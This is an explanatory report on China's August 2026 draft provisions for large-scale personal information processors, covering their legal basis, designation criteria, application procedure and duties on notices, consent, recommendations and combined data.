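# China's draft rules for large-scale personal information processors

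## What the draft is and which law it carries out

On 7 August 2026 the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator, published the Provisions on Personal Information Protection by Large-Scale Personal Information Processors (Draft for Comment). An organisation would have to apply to the CAC for designation as a large-scale processor if it handles the personal data of 10 million people or more and meets two further conditions concerning its business and its importance to the country. A designated organisation would have to keep the personal data it gathers in China within the country, in data centres that meet set conditions. It would also have to make a member of management responsible for personal information and set up an oversight committee with a majority of outsiders.

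The draft has 50 articles, according to China Daily. The public could comment by email or post until 7 September 2026. In the accompanying notice, *国家互联网信息办公室关于《大型个人信息处理者个人信息保护规定（征求意见稿）》公开征求意见的通知* (2026), the Cyberspace Administration of China says it combined and improved two drafts it had already put out for consultation. The notice gives the legal basis as the Personal Information Protection Law (PIPL), China's main data protection statute, and the Regulations on Network Data Security Management (the Network Data Regulations).

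Article 73 of the PIPL, in the official text (National People's Congress Standing Committee, *中华人民共和国个人信息保护法*, 2021), defines a personal information processor as an organisation or person that independently decides the purpose and method of handling. European readers are likely to misread the term, because European law calls this party the controller and uses "processor" for a party that handles data on someone else's instructions. Under the PIPL, a contractor that stores or analyses data for a client is an "entrusted party", with a narrower duty to keep the data safe and help the client comply. Some law firms avoid the confusion by translating the Chinese term for processor as "handler". Handling includes everything from collection to deletion, so the term covers banks and hospitals as well as internet companies.

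Under Article 60 of the PIPL, the CAC coordinates data protection across government and shares supervision of these organisations with other departments, such as the police and the telecommunications regulator, which supervise within their own fields. Article 62 puts the CAC in charge of getting detailed rules and standards written, and the August 2026 draft is one result.

### Where the rules would rank

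NPC Observer's *NPC 2023* (2023) attributes "semi-constitutional status" to China's Legislation Law, which ranks the country's legal texts. The Constitution ranks highest, followed by laws, which the National People's Congress or its Standing Committee passes. Administrative regulations, which the State Council (the cabinet) issues, rank below laws. Departmental rules, which ministries and agencies such as the CAC issue, rank below administrative regulations and must not conflict with them or with laws.

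Data protection has texts at all three levels. The Standing Committee passed the PIPL on 20 August 2021. The State Council issued the Network Data Regulations, *网络数据安全管理条例* (2024), in Order No. 790 of 24 September 2024, and they took effect on 1 January 2025. At the third level, the CAC issued its rules on compliance audits (the Audit Measures) as Order No. 18 on 12 February 2025. The law firm City-Yuwa translated them into Japanese as *個人情報保護コンプライアンス監査管理弁法* (2025). The August 2026 draft, once adopted, would be at the same level as the Audit Measures.

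The Legislation Law bars a departmental rule from adding to anyone's duties without a basis in a law or in a State Council regulation, decision or order. Each new duty in the draft therefore needs such a basis.

### Article 58 of the PIPL

The legal basis for the oversight committee is Article 58, which applies to processors that provide important internet platform services, have a huge number of users and run complex types of business. Caixin Global's *China Proposes Independent Privacy Oversight Committees for Big Tech* (2026) describes the draft as a further step in carrying out this "gatekeeper" provision. The nickname reflects such platforms' position between other businesses and their customers.

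Article 58 has four parts:

- The company must build a compliance system for personal information in line with state provisions, and set up an independent body, made up mainly of outsiders, to supervise how it protects that information.
- It must write open and fair platform rules that tell the businesses on its platform how to handle personal data.
- It must stop serving businesses on the platform that seriously break the law in handling personal data.
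- It must regularly publish a social responsibility report on personal information protection.

None of this was in the bill that the National People's Congress Standing Committee first considered in October 2020. According to the legislative reports it printed with the law, some government departments and experts then asked for heavier duties on "super-large" platforms, and the article was added at the second reading in April 2021. That version already included the outside supervisory body and the duties to cut off offenders and to report. The requirement for fair platform rules followed in August. The compliance system came last, in a report dated 19 August 2021, one day before the vote.

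The article gives no figure for a "huge" number of users and no test for an "important" service. It also does not specify the supervisory body's size, who chooses the outside members, or what they can do if the company ignores them. The largest platforms have had a duty to set up such a body since the PIPL took effect on 1 November 2021, but without binding rules on its size or powers. The August 2026 draft would set these rules. Legal Daily's *大型个人信息处理者个人信息保护规定公开征求意见* (2026) reports that a company would also have six months from designation to form its committee.

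Other parts of the draft are based on Articles 40 and 52 of the PIPL. Article 40 already requires processors above a volume set by the CAC to store their data in China, and Article 52 requires those above a set volume to appoint a person responsible for data protection. The draft's rules on moving a person's data to another company refer to Article 25 of the Network Data Regulations.

The draft matches Article 58 least closely on who must have a committee. The article concerns internet platforms, whereas the draft has dropped the word "platform" from its title and would also cover companies with several lines of business that involve personal data. In *China proposes enhanced data protection rules for large-scale personal information handlers* (2026), the law firm Reed Smith expects makers of smart devices, health care companies and financial firms to fall within scope. Some of these companies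 run large platforms, but for those that don't, Article 58 is a doubtful basis for a mandatory committee, and the CAC would probably have to rely on its general rule-making task under Article 62.

### From statute to merged draft

The first attempt to add detail to Article 58 was a technical standard. Digital Policy Alert (2023), a tracker of digital regulation, records that the national committee for information security standards, TC260, consulted from 25 August to 24 October 2023 on draft requirements for the supervisory bodies of large internet companies. The draft evidently became *GB/T 45404-2025* (2025), which comes from the same committee and has a nearly identical title. The authorities issued it on 28 March 2025, effective 1 October 2025. GB/T marks a recommended national standard, so companies need not follow it.

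The standard's definition of a large internet company comes almost word for word from Article 58. The standard adds that the committee should have seven to fifteen members, at least two-thirds of them external. The seven-member minimum and the two-thirds share both reappear in the August 2026 draft. The drafters of this first template included Renmin University of China, several state research institutes, and companies that would plausibly need such a committee: Alibaba, Ant Group, Baidu, Huawei, Xiaomi and the company behind Douyin, the Chinese counterpart of TikTok.

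On 12 September 2025 the CAC followed with draft binding rules on oversight committees at large online platforms (the committee draft). The comment period was one month, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration opened consultation on draft regulations on establishment of personal information* (2025). According to Clifford Chance's *China consults on the Provisions on the Establishment of Personal Information Protection* (2025), the draft covered platforms with complex business, either more than 50 million registered users or 10 million monthly active users, and data handling that materially affected national security or the economy.

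A second text (the platform draft) followed ten weeks later, on 22 November 2025. The CAC issued it jointly with the Ministry of Public Security and took comments until 22 December, according to CMS's *China issues Draft Rules on Personal Information Protection for Large Online Platforms* (2025). It covered the handling of personal data more broadly, including the executive in charge of it. Cooley's *中国年末发布多项网络与数据安全重要法规征求意见稿* (2025) lists the same two user figures among the draft's criteria.

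China therefore had two pending drafts aimed at much the same companies, each providing for its own official list of them. The CAC gave no reason for the merger in its August 2026 notice, but the overlap is an obvious reason. The merged draft also measures companies by the number of people whose data they handle, instead of the number of users on their platforms. Only the CAC's name appears on the notice, although the police remain among the supervising authorities.

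### Tiers by number of people

Reed Smith reads the draft as one half of a policy of "tiered administration", in which duties grow with the scale and impact of a company's data handling. The other half is a set of simplified rules for small processors. The tiers come from several texts, one of which is still a draft, rather than from a single statute.

| People whose data the company handles | What applies | Legal text | Position in December 2026 |
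|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 100,000 | Simpler ways of meeting ordinary duties | Small-processor rules | In force since 1 September 2026 |
| 1 million or more | Appoint a protection officer and report the officer's details to the CAC | PIPL, Article 52; Audit Measures, Article 12 | In force |
| More than 10 million | Compliance audit at least every two years | Audit Measures, Article 4 | In force since 1 May 2025 |
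| 10 million or more, with two further conditions | Designation, oversight committee and the other duties of a large processor | August 2026 draft | Not adopted |

The rules for the lowest tier, small processors, are the newest in force. The CAC and the Ministry of Public Security released them on 22 July 2026, just over two weeks before the draft for large processors. In Xinhua's *两部门公布《小型个人信息处理者个人信息保护简化措施规定》* (2026), a CAC official presents them as a way to cut compliance costs for small companies without giving up basic security. A company counts as small only if it handles the data of fewer than 100,000 people. That number includes everyone whose data the company currently handles, but not people whose data it has lawfully deleted (CMS, 2026). Employees and job applicants count as well as customers, according to a law-firm article, Mondaq's *《小型个人信息处理者个人信息保护简化措施规定》即将施行* (2026).

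A small processor can publish a shorter privacy notice and audit itself with a checklist once every five years. Its duties on sensitive data, minors' data and transfers abroad stay the same. It is less clear how many companies will benefit. Duan, Wang and colleagues (2026), lawyers at Han Kun who wrote about the April 2026 draft of these rules, point out that an internet business can pass 100,000 users quickly. They expect the relief to last longer for manufacturers, small clinics and standalone shops.

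Since 2021, Article 52 of the PIPL has required companies to appoint a protection officer if they handle personal information above a volume set by the CAC. The CAC did not set that volume, 1 million people, until the Audit Measures of February 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *China's DPO Reporting Requirement Now in Effect* (2025), and on 18 July 2025 it opened an online system through which companies must report the officer's details. The reports go to the municipal office of the CAC, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China adopted order on reporting of personal information protection* (2025). Companies between the small and large tiers otherwise remain under the PIPL's ordinary duties.

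Chinese data law already uses the ten-million figure, since processors that handle the personal information of more than ten million people automatically fall under the two-year audit cycle. The August 2026 draft would add the status of large processor, which would also depend on the further conditions and a formal decision by the CAC.

### Status in December 2026

The text was still a draft in early December 2026, and the CAC had not announced a final version. Digital Policy Alert (2026) lists its status as "processing consultation", a stage that began when comments closed on 7 September, and records no adoption.

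In August Reed Smith forecast that the CAC would finalise the rules "in the near term", citing the pace of recent rule-making and the regulator's evident wish to complete the tiers. The small-processor rules lend this some support, since their final text appeared on 22 July 2026, 80 days after comments closed on 3 May. At the same pace, the final rules for large processors would have appeared in late November, but they were not issued by then. The committee draft is a less encouraging precedent. Its comment period ended in October 2025, and ten months later the CAC incorporated it into a new draft instead of adopting it. Neither case is a strong basis for a prediction, and the large-processor rules are longer and require far more of companies than the small-processor rules.

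The wording may also change. As Duan and colleagues read the April draft for small processors, a person who knowingly volunteered sensitive data, such as a face scan, would not have had to consent separately. According to CMS, the final version of those rules does not extend simplified consent to sensitive data.

Until the CAC adopts a final text, the draft is not binding and regulators enforce existing law. ITHome's *违法违规收集使用个人信息，86 款移动应用被通报* (2026) reproduces an enforcement notice, reported on 24 November 2026, that names 86 mobile apps for unlawful collection or use of personal data. The notice's legal grounds include the PIPL and the Network Data Regulations. The most common fault, found in 55 of the apps, including Grab and Duolingo, was a privacy policy that failed to itemise what data the app collected and why.

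## Who counts as a large processor, and how to apply for designation

If the CAC adopts the draft, its special duties will bind a company only after the authorities have designated that company as a large processor. Article 2 of the August 2026 draft lists three criteria, which the authorities must consider together (综合考虑):

- Size: the company handles the personal information of 10 million or more people.
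- Business: it provides important network services that involve personal information, or it has several lines of business and handles personal information in them.
- Impact: its handling of personal information has a major effect on national security, the economy, social stability, or public health and safety.

Ten million people are less than 1% of China's population, and Reed Smith thinks many businesses could reach that number, including e-commerce operators and other companies that mainly serve consumers. Articles 2 and 3 do not explain how to count people. The most likely guide is the rules for small processors, which also use a number of people as their threshold. According to Mondaq's *化繁为简，合规减负* (2026), processors count people rather than records under those rules, so a customer who appears in the sales, repair and marketing databases counts once.

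The business criterion is looser. Article 2 doesn't define an "important" network service, and a company can also meet the criterion just by having several lines of business, which, read literally, would include a guesthouse with a restaurant.

Article 2 gives no figures or indicators for the impact criterion, but it names the same four interests as the definition of "important data" in the Network Data Regulations: national security, the economy, social stability, and public health and safety. Data is "important" under that definition if its leak or misuse could directly endanger any of these. If the authorities have already confirmed that a company holds important data about its customers, the company will struggle to argue that its data handling has no major impact.

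Corporate groups must also decide which companies' customers to count together. Reed Smith advises them to check the criteria for each legal entity, product and line of business. Under the PIPL, the processor is whoever decides why and how to handle the data, which suggests counting by legal entity. But a parent company that makes those decisions for all its subsidiaries could be the processor for their combined customers.

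### Whether a company must meet all three criteria

Article 3 sets out which companies must apply for designation, and Article 2 which companies the authorities may designate. Published summaries of the draft conflict, mainly on the duty to apply.

Reed Smith says a company must apply only if it meets all three criteria. China Briefing, a publication of the advisory firm Dezan Shira & Associates, describes a much wider duty, under which a company must apply if it handles the data of over 10 million people or if, by its own assessment, it meets one of the other two criteria. USITO's *Call for Comments* (2026), a notice from a US technology industry group, mentions only the 10 million people criterion, but it is a short summary for members, so it is weak evidence that the group has considered how the criteria combine.

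The disagreement comes from one sentence in Article 3, where two descriptions joined by 和 ("and") modify the noun "personal information processors". The first is that they handle the data of 10 million or more people. The second is that they judge themselves to meet the conditions in items two and three of Article 2. The sentence could cover only companies that fit both descriptions, or all companies that fit either one. The same ambiguity exists in English. A rule that gives free parking to "visitors who are over 70 and who use a wheelchair" most naturally covers visitors who meet both conditions, but it could also be read as covering those who meet either one.

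Even the generous version would cover a company only if it reaches 10 million people or meets both the business criterion and the impact criterion. To get China Briefing's rule, which accepts 10 million people or "one of the other two", a reader must also treat the comma between "item two" and "item three" as an "or".

Other parts of the draft support Reed Smith's reading. Article 3 lacks the standard formula 有下列情形之一的, "in any one of the following circumstances", which Article 11, on separate consent, and Article 23, on deletion, use when one item on a list is enough. Article 3 also directs regulators to press a company to apply if it "meets the designation conditions" and has not applied, which implies that the duty to apply covers the same companies as the test for designation. Finally, the any-one reading is absurd in practice, because the family that owns the guesthouse and restaurant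 would have to apply to the national regulator even if it had only 5,000 customers and enjoyed the simplified duties of a small processor.

The cumulative reading fits the Chinese text better, though China Briefing's reading has a practical advantage. A company can count its customers, but it can't easily judge its effect on national security, and a wide duty to apply would leave that judgement to the CAC. This might explain why a regulator would want such a rule, but it isn't evidence that the drafters wrote one.

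It is less clear whether a company must meet every condition to be designated. The platform draft told the authorities to "mainly consider" a list of *factors* (因素), which suggests weighing one against another. The August 2026 draft lists *conditions* (条件), a word that suggests minimum requirements, but the authorities must still "consider" them together. The Mondaq article on the start of the small-processor rules cites Article 2 of the draft and describes scale, complexity and impact as factors that sort companies into tiers. Article 2 also lacks the phrase 同时符合 ("meets at the same time"), which Chinese drafters can use to make every item in a list compulsory.

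The difference matters most for companies just below the 10 million threshold. If each condition is a minimum, the CAC cannot designate a company with 9 million customers, however sensitive their data. The authorities could designate that company for a severe impact if they may weigh the conditions against each other. The rule on removal refers to a company that "no longer meets" the conditions, which suggests that each is a minimum. The CAC could clarify this by adding 同时符合 ("simultaneously meets") to the final text.

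### Three invented companies

Suppose a company has 12 million users and its only service is a chatbot. It meets the size criterion, but because it offers a single service, it meets the business criterion only if the chatbot is an "important network service". On the cumulative reading, the company must apply only if it concludes that the chatbot is important and that its handling of users' conversations has a major effect on, for example, social stability. If it concludes in good faith that either condition is not met, it has no duty to apply, though regulators may disagree and press it to do so. On the any-one reading, it must apply because it has 12 million users, and the CAC then decides how important the chatbot is.

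A hotel group with 30 million loyalty scheme members that also runs restaurants and a travel agency would meet the size and business criteria. On the cumulative reading, its duty to apply would then depend on impact. Its records show where members stayed and when, and a foreign intelligence service could use them to trace officials' movements. The group would therefore find it hard to rule out an effect on national security and should probably apply. On the any-one reading, it would have to apply regardless of its impact.

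The readings differ most for a health platform with 6 million patients. Online consultations for that many people are plausibly an important network service with a major effect on public health. But the platform falls below the 10 million threshold, unless doctors, patients' relatives and other people in its records bring the total to 10 million. Below the threshold, it has no duty to apply on the cumulative reading but must apply on the any-one reading. Article 2 is ambiguous about whether 10 million is also a minimum for designation. If it is, the platform would have to apply for a status that the CAC could not give it. The any-one reading therefore makes sense for this company only if the CAC may also designate companies below 10 million.

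### From self-assessment to the public list

Article 3 sets no method for the self-assessment and no deadline for applying once a company passes the threshold of 10 million people. Reed Smith advises qualifying companies to apply "in a timely manner". The company applies to the national CAC through the CAC's office in its province. It must submit documents according to "relevant requirements", which Article 3 does not list.

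The provincial office has 15 working days from receipt to check that the application is complete. If documents are missing, it must return the application and list all of them at once. If the application is complete, the office forwards it to the national CAC with a preliminary opinion on whether to designate the company.

The CAC has 15 working days, about three weeks, to check that the application materials are complete. China Briefing writes that the CAC will review them "within 15 days", which could be mistaken for the time limit for a decision. The national CAC then decides together with the national telecommunications and police authorities, and Article 3 sets no time limit for that decision. The authorities publish the result as a list of large processors. Article 3 does not provide for a hearing, written reasons or an appeal, so a company that objects to its designation would have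 to rely on general administrative law.

Companies have little reason to apply, because applying invites closer supervision, conditions on their data centres and a committee of outsiders, with no obvious benefit. An applicant must also declare that its handling of data has a major effect on the country. If the CAC, the telecommunications regulator or the police, at provincial level or above, consider that a company meets the conditions but has not applied, they must press it to apply. Reed Smith describes this as a power to require an application, but the Chinese verb, 督促, is closer to "urge", and Article 3 does not cover a company that still refuses. The CAC could perhaps list such a company anyway, because the clause on drawing up the list does not limit it to applicants.

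Article 29 of the Network Data Regulations already requires companies in China to identify and declare their important data, after which the authorities notify them or publish the result. Under Article 37, companies that follow this procedure need not submit data for a security assessment as important data before sending it abroad, unless the authorities have notified them or announced that it is important. Article 3 of the draft has no similar protection for a company that assesses itself in good faith and wrongly concludes that it need not apply.

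Outsiders would have trouble judging whether self-assessment works. Article 3 requires the authorities to publish the list, but not the number of applications, refusals or prompts. The clearest warning sign would be if well-known companies with far more than 10 million customers were missing, but outsiders could not tell from the list whether a missing company had failed to apply or the CAC had decided not to designate it.

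Article 3 of the PIPL also covers organisations abroad that handle the data of people in China to offer them products or services. Such a company could have 10 million customers in China but no home province through which to apply. Under Article 26 of the Network Data Regulations, a foreign company that must have an office or representative in China reports the details of that office or representative to the CAC's local municipal office. The CAC could use the same location to decide which provincial office receives the application.

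A company that believes it has not met the conditions for six months in a row can apply through the provincial office to be removed from the list. If the size criterion is a minimum, a company whose numbers fell to 9 million on 1 October 2027, and stayed there, could apply from 1 April 2028. Removal is not automatic, and Article 3 sets no deadline for a decision, so the company would presumably keep its duties while it waited.

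### The filing after designation, and a calendar

A newly designated company has 30 working days to file information with the CAC's municipal office. According to China Briefing, the filing contains:

- basic information about the protection officer
- the measures that ensure the officer can carry out the role
- basic information about the data centre, including its operator, internal management system and security measures
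- the signed contract, if an outside data centre operator handles the data.

The company must report any change within 30 working days. It can have another party file on its behalf if its contract with the data centre operator provides for this.

Most large processors would already have reported the officer's details, because the existing reporting duty starts at 1 million people. The main new information they would have to submit is about data centres.

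The platform draft had stricter deadlines for changes, with 20 working days for the officer and the company's personal information department and 10 for the data centre. It required companies to report the officer's details to the national CAC "promptly", without a fixed number of days.

The calendar below follows an imagined company that the authorities designate on 1 March 2027. It assumes the CAC has adopted the draft unchanged before the company applies, and that the authorities publish the list on the day they decide. Dates counted in working days allow for weekends and the Qingming festival on Monday 5 April, but the official holiday schedule could shift them slightly.

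| Date | Step | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| 4 January 2027 | The company submits a complete application | No fixed deadline |
| 25 January 2027 | Last day for the provincial office to check completeness | 15 working days from receipt |
| 1 March 2027 | The authorities designate the company and publish the list | No time limit for the decision |
| 13 April 2027 | Last day to file details of the protection officer and data centre | 30 working days from designation |
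| 30 June 2027 | Possible deadline for a social responsibility report on 2026 | First half of each year |
| 1 September 2027 | Last day to set up the oversight committee | Six months from designation |
| 31 March 2028 | Last day to report on the committee's work in 2027 | First quarter of each year |
| 30 June 2028 | Last day to publish the social responsibility report on 2027 | First half of each year |

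The entry for June 2027 is uncertain. Article 30 of the draft requires a large processor to publish, in the first half of each year, a report on how it protected personal information in the previous year. The article makes no exception for new large processors, so, read literally, it would give the company four months to report on a year in which it was not yet a large processor. Large platforms should have such a report ready, because Article 44 of the Network Data Regulations already requires one every year, but a hotel group or a manufacturer might have to prepare one from scratch.

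The report on the committee, due in March 2028, may contain little because the committee will have existed for only four months of 2027 if the company takes the full six months to set it up.

The storage rules in Articles 13 and 14 leave less time because they contain no grace period. A company that uses an unsuitable data centre could be in breach on 1 March 2027, so it would be wise to check the data centre before applying.

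### From "platform" to "processor"

Under the platform draft, companies did not have to apply for designation. The CAC, the Ministry of Public Security and other departments were to identify large platforms, list them in a catalogue and keep it up to date.

| | Platform draft, November 2025 | August 2026 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Companies covered | Large online platforms built and operated in China | Large processors, whether or not they run platforms |
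| Size | 50 million registered users or 10 million monthly active users | 10 million people |
| Business | Important network services, or several types of business | The same alternatives, if they involve personal information |
| Impact | Harm if the data leaks or someone alters or destroys it | Effect of the company's handling of personal information |
| Other grounds | Any circumstances that the CAC and the Ministry of Public Security specify | None |
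| First step | Regulators compile a catalogue | The company assesses itself and applies |

The new size criterion will cover more companies. A shopping app with 30 million registered users and 4 million monthly active users fell below both of the old figures but has three times the new one. The invented hotel group would also have fallen below the old figures, since its 30 million members are short of 50 million and few people book a hotel every month. The new criterion also counts staff, parcel recipients and anyone else whose data the company holds, while the old figures counted only users.

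The impact criterion has also changed. Under the platform draft, the authorities were to consider what would happen if data leaked or was damaged. Under the August 2026 draft, they consider how the company handles data, so they could also take into account normal business uses of the data, such as profiling customers. The draft now mentions public health and safety by name, which makes it easier to include health companies. The new test is narrower in one respect, because the CAC has dropped the clause that allowed regulators to add further grounds.

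Some press coverage, including China Daily (2026), still uses the old term "large platforms" for the businesses the draft regulates, which could lead an insurer or a hotel group to think that the rules do not apply to it. The regulatory news service MLex, however, describes the draft as "expanding oversight beyond internet platforms" in *China targets large personal-data handlers with tougher privacy rules*. Similarly, Digital Policy Alert's *Regulations on Protection of Personal Information by Large-Scale Personal Information Processors* (2026) classes the affected economic activity as "cross-cutting".

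The draft's wording confirms that not every large processor is a platform. Article 29, on supervising businesses that sell through a platform, begins with "large processors that provide network platform services". The drafters would not have needed that phrase if all large processors were platforms.

### Whether the CAC can extend platform duties to other companies

The wider scope poses a legal problem for two duties, the oversight committee and the annual social responsibility report. Both come from Article 58 of the PIPL, which covers only platforms, so the CAC needs another basis in a law or a State Council text to extend them to other companies. The draft's other main duties raise less doubt, because the PIPL articles behind them apply based on the volume of data and already cover hotels and insurers.

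The Network Data Regulations, the obvious State Council text to check, do not supply the missing basis. They cover two separate categories of company. Article 62 defines a "large network platform" by the same user figures as the platform draft, together with complex business and a major effect on the country. Article 44 requires these platforms to publish the annual report and describe in it the work of a supervisory body made up mainly of outsiders. Article 28 applies to any company that handles the data of 10 million or more people. Such a company must appoint a head of network data security, set up a body to manage that work, and protect its data in a merger or bankruptcy, but Article 28 does not require outside supervisors. The August 2026 draft combines Article 28's threshold of 10 million people with a committee that the Regulations mention only for large platforms.

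The remaining legal basis is the CAC's general rule-making task under Article 62 of the PIPL. CMS (2026) explains that the same article specifically calls for tailored rules for small processors, which gave those rules firmer support. Those rules also make existing duties easier to meet. The general task is a weaker basis for giving companies a duty that the PIPL reserves for platforms.

"Platform" could also be read broadly. A hotel group whose booking app also sells other companies' tours and car hire arguably provides a platform service, though the CAC would still have to show that the service is important. This argument does not work for an insurer that sells only its own policies, however many customers it has.

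The CAC could avoid the problem by using the wording already in Article 29 to limit the committee and the annual report to large processors that provide platform services. If it wants to keep the wider scope, the State Council could amend the Network Data Regulations to require other companies to have a committee too. Without either change, the insurer could reasonably argue that it needs no oversight committee, although few companies would want to argue this with their own regulator.

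## What the draft asks for in notices, consent, recommendations and deletion

Articles 8 to 12, 17 to 19 and 21 to 23 of the August 2026 draft would govern how a large processor deals with the people whose data it holds. China Briefing points out that many of the draft's clauses restate duties companies already have. The new requirements are mostly lists, deadlines and settings, which an inspector can check more easily than a general principle. In the table, "Regulations" means the Network Data Regulations.

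| Article | Subject | Existing law | What the draft adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | General principles | PIPL, Article 5 | Nothing of substance |
| 9 | Collecting only what is necessary | PIPL, Article 6; Regulations, Article 22 | Nothing of substance |
| 10 | Privacy notice | PIPL, Article 17; Regulations, Article 21 | Entries for each function, phone permission and software kit |
| 11 | Separate and parental consent | PIPL, Articles 23, 25, 29, 31 and 39 | A convenient channel for parents |
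| 12 | New consent and withdrawal | PIPL, Articles 14 and 15 | A list of what the person has agreed to |
| 17 | Automated recommendations | PIPL, Article 24; Regulations, Article 42 | Wider reach, and an end to use of the data for recommendations |
| 18 | Combined data | PIPL, Article 28 | An express duty to check the result |
| 19 | Transfer at a user's request | PIPL, Article 45; Regulations, Article 25 | Deadlines and a data format |
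| 21 | Sharing with other processors | PIPL, Article 23; Regulations, Article 12 | Priority for de-identified data, and logs of transfers |
| 22 | Publication and public data | PIPL, Articles 25, 27 and 55 | De-identification, and an easy way to refuse |
| 23 | Retention and deletion | PIPL, Articles 19 and 47 | An answer within 15 working days if the company refuses |

Companies must already meet the duties in the third column, whatever happens to the draft.

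### The privacy notice as a list

Before a company handles people's data, the PIPL requires it to tell them who it is, what it will do with the data and how they can exercise their rights. Most companies do this in a privacy notice. Since January 2025, Article 21 of the Regulations has also required them to itemise what they collect and what they pass to others, in a list or similar form. Article 10 of the draft would require them to break that list down by function, so a map app would need separate entries for navigation and for saved places.

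For each function, the company must state the purpose, the method and the types of data. It must name the phone permissions the function uses, such as camera access, and say how often it uses them. If the function involves sensitive personal information, the company must explain why it needs the data and how the handling affects the person.

Another list covers software development kits, ready-made code that developers build into apps, for example to show maps or take payments. A kit can send data to the company that made it without the user noticing. Article 10 requires the list to give each kit's name, version, main function and operator, the types of data it collects, and a way to reach its full privacy rules.

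The notice must also name the protection officer, list other processors that receive the data, and state how long the company keeps the data and what it does with it afterwards. According to Mondaq, small processors can limit the notice to their name, a contact for requests, the purpose and method of processing, the types of data and the retention period, and a shop can post it on the wall.

An entry for Morning Mile, an invented running app, could look like this:

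| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Function | Recording a run |
| Purpose | To draw the route and calculate distance and speed |
| Types of data | Precise location and time (sensitive: the data shows the user's movements) |
| Method | The app sends the data to our servers, which store it with the user's account |
| Permission and frequency | Precise location, once every 5 seconds between "start" and "stop" |
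| Why we need sensitive data | The app cannot draw a route without it |
| Effect on the user | A leak could reveal where the user lives and when the home is empty |
| Software kit | PathKit (package name pathkit.map), version 4.2, from Pathkit Maps; draws the map; collects precise location and phone model; full rules under "Settings > Partners" |
| Other recipients | None |
| Retention | 12 months after the run, then deletion |
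| User's choices | View, copy, correct, transfer or delete runs under "My data"; withdraw consent under "Settings > Consent" |

The entry could fail for being vague if Morning Mile wrote only that it "may use location and other information to improve the service", because users could not tell which function reads their location or how often. An inspector would find this fault just by reading the notice. It resembles the most common fault among the 86 apps that regulators named for mishandling personal data.

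An entry can also look complete but be untrue. Suppose version 4.3 of PathKit starts collecting the list of apps on the user's phone, and Morning Mile adopts it without changing the notice. Only a technical test of the data leaving the phone would reveal the omission.

Article 10 requires companies to tell people about any change to the listed items, which include each kit's version number, so even an update that only fixes a bug seems to require a message to every user. An app with 30 kits might have to send such messages every week, and few people would read them. The CAC could limit the requirement to updates that change what a kit collects.

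Reed Smith says most companies, particularly small and medium-sized ones, have not strictly followed the existing list rule. The firm gives no figures, but the November enforcement notice is consistent with its claim. Reed Smith expects regulators to pay particular attention to the format of large processors' notices, because the CAC repeated the requirement. Lusheng Law Firm's *New Regulations On Personal Information Collection And Use By Internet Applications* (2026) reports that the CAC has also consulted on rules about how apps collect and use personal data.

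### Consent and its withdrawal

A company doesn't always need consent to process personal information. *China proposes significant amendments to the National Standard on Personal Information Protection* (Li and Zhou, 2026) lists other legal grounds under the PIPL, including performing a contract, managing staff and carrying out statutory duties. For example, a restaurant can use a customer's address to deliver a meal.

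Where a large processor does rely on consent, Article 11 requires separate consent, meaning consent that a person gives specifically for one kind of handling, before the company:

- gives the data to another processor
- sends it abroad
- publishes it
- handles sensitive personal information.

Laws and administrative regulations can add other cases. The PIPL already contains all four of the listed cases, but it leaves some doubt about whether companies that rely on a legal ground other than consent also need separate consent. Its Article 29 requires separate consent for sensitive data without mentioning the other grounds, so a clinic that needs a patient's records to perform its contract with her may be unsure whether it must ask. Article 11 of the draft covers only handling "based on individual consent", which suggests that the clinic need not ask. Article 22 of the Regulations has the same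 limit. For publication, however, Article 22 of the draft requires separate consent whatever the legal ground.

A revision of GB/T 35273, the recommended national standard on personal information security, may provide more guidance on legal grounds. The standards committee TC260 published draft amendments on 17 June 2026 and took comments until 16 August. According to Li and Zhou, a new chapter explains when each ground applies, and a new appendix gives examples from particular industries. Companies and regulators widely use the standard as a benchmark for compliance with the PIPL.

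Existing law already requires the company to get consent from a parent or other guardian for children under 14. Article 11 adds a convenient channel for guardians to give and withdraw that consent. The article does not explain how a company should check whether a user is under 14 or whether the consenting adult is the guardian. A child could enter a false birth year or tap a button marked "I am the parent". The company's records would show nothing wrong, so the problem would probably be discovered only through complaints from parents.

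Under Article 12, a company must ask for consent again if it changes the purpose, the method or the types of data, and it must make withdrawal easy. Both duties come from the PIPL, but the draft adds a structured list of what the person has already agreed to, from which they can choose. Unlike a privacy notice, which describes what the company does in general, this list would have to reflect each person's choices. A Morning Mile user who allowed access to location but refused access to contacts would see only location on the list. To produce it, the company must keep a record of each user's consents, which could mean rebuilding older systems that store a single "agreed" for the whole notice.

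Article 23 requires a company to delete a person's data after they withdraw consent, even if they don't request deletion. The Regulations also forbid companies to keep asking for consent from people who have refused it. The draft does not repeat that ban, but the ban would still apply.

### Switching off recommendations

Article 17 applies when a large processor uses automated decisions to send people content or marketing. A shopping app might infer from a woman's searches that she has a baby, attach the tag "new parent" to her account and fill her home page with nappies. Under Article 17, the app must let her turn off personalised recommendations with a switch that is easy to understand, find and use. Once she turns them off, the company must stop using the relevant data for that purpose. She must also be able to delete the tag.

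Article 42 of the Regulations already requires the switch and the deletion of tags, but only from platform providers and only for content they push to users. The draft would extend both requirements to marketing and to other large processors, such as an insurer that advertises its own policies. The PIPL covers marketing by any company, but it lets the company offer either a version that ignores personal traits or a convenient way to refuse.

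Without the duty to stop using the data, an app could remove the label "recommended for you" and go on ranking products by the user's history. Researchers could test for this with two accounts, one that has searched for baby products and one that has searched for fishing gear. If the home pages still differ in the same way after both accounts turn recommendations off, the company is probably still using the histories.

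Article 17 only stops the company from using the woman's search history for recommendations, so it can keep the history and use it for other lawful purposes, such as detecting fraud. If she deletes the tag but leaves recommendations on, the article doesn't stop the app from attaching it again after her next search for nappies.

### When combined data becomes sensitive

The PIPL defines sensitive personal information by the harm that a leak or misuse could easily cause. Its examples include medical data, religious belief and a person's movements. Ordinary data can meet this definition once a company combines it.

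Suppose a food delivery service knows that a customer often orders from halal restaurants. This reveals little about the customer's religion, since people of many faiths eat there, and neither do the order times alone. But if the company combines the two and sees that for one month each year the customer orders only after sunset, the record suggests that the customer is a Muslim who fasts during Ramadan.

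Article 18 would require the company to identify the combined record as sensitive and protect it accordingly. If the company relies on consent, it would need separate consent, and its notice would have to explain why it needs the record and how the handling affects the customer. Technically, the PIPL already requires this, because its definition of sensitive information does not depend on where data came from. In practice, the draft would stop a company from defending a revealing profile by pointing out that each database behind it was harmless.

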